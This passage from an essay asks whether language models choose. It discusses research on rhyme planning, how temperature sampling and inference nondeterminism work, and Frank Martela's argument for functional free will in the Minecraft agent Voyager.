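Two papers from 2026 reach different conclusions about how common planning is. *What's the Plan?* reports that changing a model's activity at the end of the first line to favour a different rhyme also affects the words leading up to the rhyme. It finds this in many models, some with only about a billion parameters, and calls the mechanism universal. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* counts a model as planning only if it represents a future word and that representation shapes the words before it. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" should first write "an" rather than "a". The paper finds that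 this ability grows with size in the Qwen3 family of models. On couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

The results may be compatible. It is easier to show that a model responds to a rhyme researchers have inserted than to show that it would have planned one unaided. Evidence of unaided planning matters more for choice, because a model that can follow a plan it is given is able to act on an option but hasn't selected one.

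### Sampling adds chance, not choice

Language models often give different answers to the same question, which is a much simpler reason they seem to have alternatives. But this variation usually comes from the random draw that picks each word after the network has computed the probabilities.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to word i, then at temperature T the probability of drawing it is:

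pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T), with the sum taken over all words j

Suppose only two words are possible, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A temperature of 1 leaves those probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 raises the first word's probability to 0.69, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.55. As the temperature approaches 0, the first word's probability approaches 1. By convention, a temperature of 0 means always taking the most probable word.

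Given the same text, the network performs the same calculation at every temperature. If it represented both "rabbit" and "habit" before starting a line, it would do so whether or not a random draw followed. Raising the temperature makes the output more varied but less dependent on the scores the network gives each word. If a language model chose only because its output varies, it would therefore choose most at very high temperatures, when its words are nearly random.

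Chance can still be useful if something selects from the results. For example, a program can sample ten answers to a mathematical problem, check each one and keep an answer that passes. Like Thorndike's cats, the program generates options by chance, but it selects one by checking them.

Even at a temperature of 0, a model can give different answers to the same question. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked a model 1,000 times to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because the server handles requests in groups, and the size of the group affects the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round off as they go, so a different order can give a slightly different total, and occasionally this changes which word is the most probable. After He and colleagues made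 the order independent of the group size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

As with the threads in the sorting experiments, the rules were deterministic, but the process also depended on something outside the task. Nobody would say the model lost the ability to choose when the engineers fixed the rounding.

### Martela's case for functional free will

The philosopher and psychologist Frank Martela argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Free Will* (2025) that some agents built on language models have free will. He draws on Dennett's intentional stance and on List's account, which requires goals, genuine alternatives and control over one's actions. Martela calls his version "functional" because it depends on whether we need to attribute these three things to a system to understand and predict what it does. He doesn't claim that such agents are conscious or that they can alter the course of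 physics.

Martela's main example is Voyager, a program that plays the video game Minecraft using the language model GPT-4. Voyager proposes tasks for itself, such as making a pickaxe, and writes code to carry them out. It revises code that fails and stores working code for later use. After repeated failures, it moves on to another task. He argues that the only workable way to explain all this is to say that Voyager has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He says the same about Spitenik, a fictional assassin drone.

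Martela is right that listing GPT-4's internal numbers wouldn't help predict whether Voyager will look for iron next. Voyager is also a better candidate for free will than the chess computer, which List says has none, because nobody has a simple rule for what Voyager will do.

But the lack of another workable explanation isn't strong evidence of choice, as the thunderstorm example showed. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2 2B can both complete a rhyming couplet, and a reader could explain either one's second line by saying that the model picked a rhyme and wrote towards it. The experiments suggest that Haiku does this but Gemma doesn't. So an explanation that refers to alternatives can be useful even if the system never represented any.

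The experiments also help Martela by providing evidence of alternatives that doesn't depend on what an observer finds useful. If researchers could suppress the plan to look for iron inside an agent like Voyager, and it then looked for coal because coal had been its second option, his claim that it faces alternatives would be much stronger. The experiments on rhymes and box-pushing routes show that networks can work this way, but they aren't evidence that Voyager does. Outside researchers couldn't run the experiment on the original Voyager because OpenAI kept the inner workings of GPT-4, its underlying model, private.

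Voyager's alternatives don't come from random sampling either. Its developers set the temperature to 0 for everything except proposing tasks, where they used 0.1 to make the tasks a little more varied. They also told it to discover as many different things as possible, so it chooses its tasks to pursue a goal they gave it. Martela's conditions allow this, since a person can also choose freely how to carry out a task someone else set.
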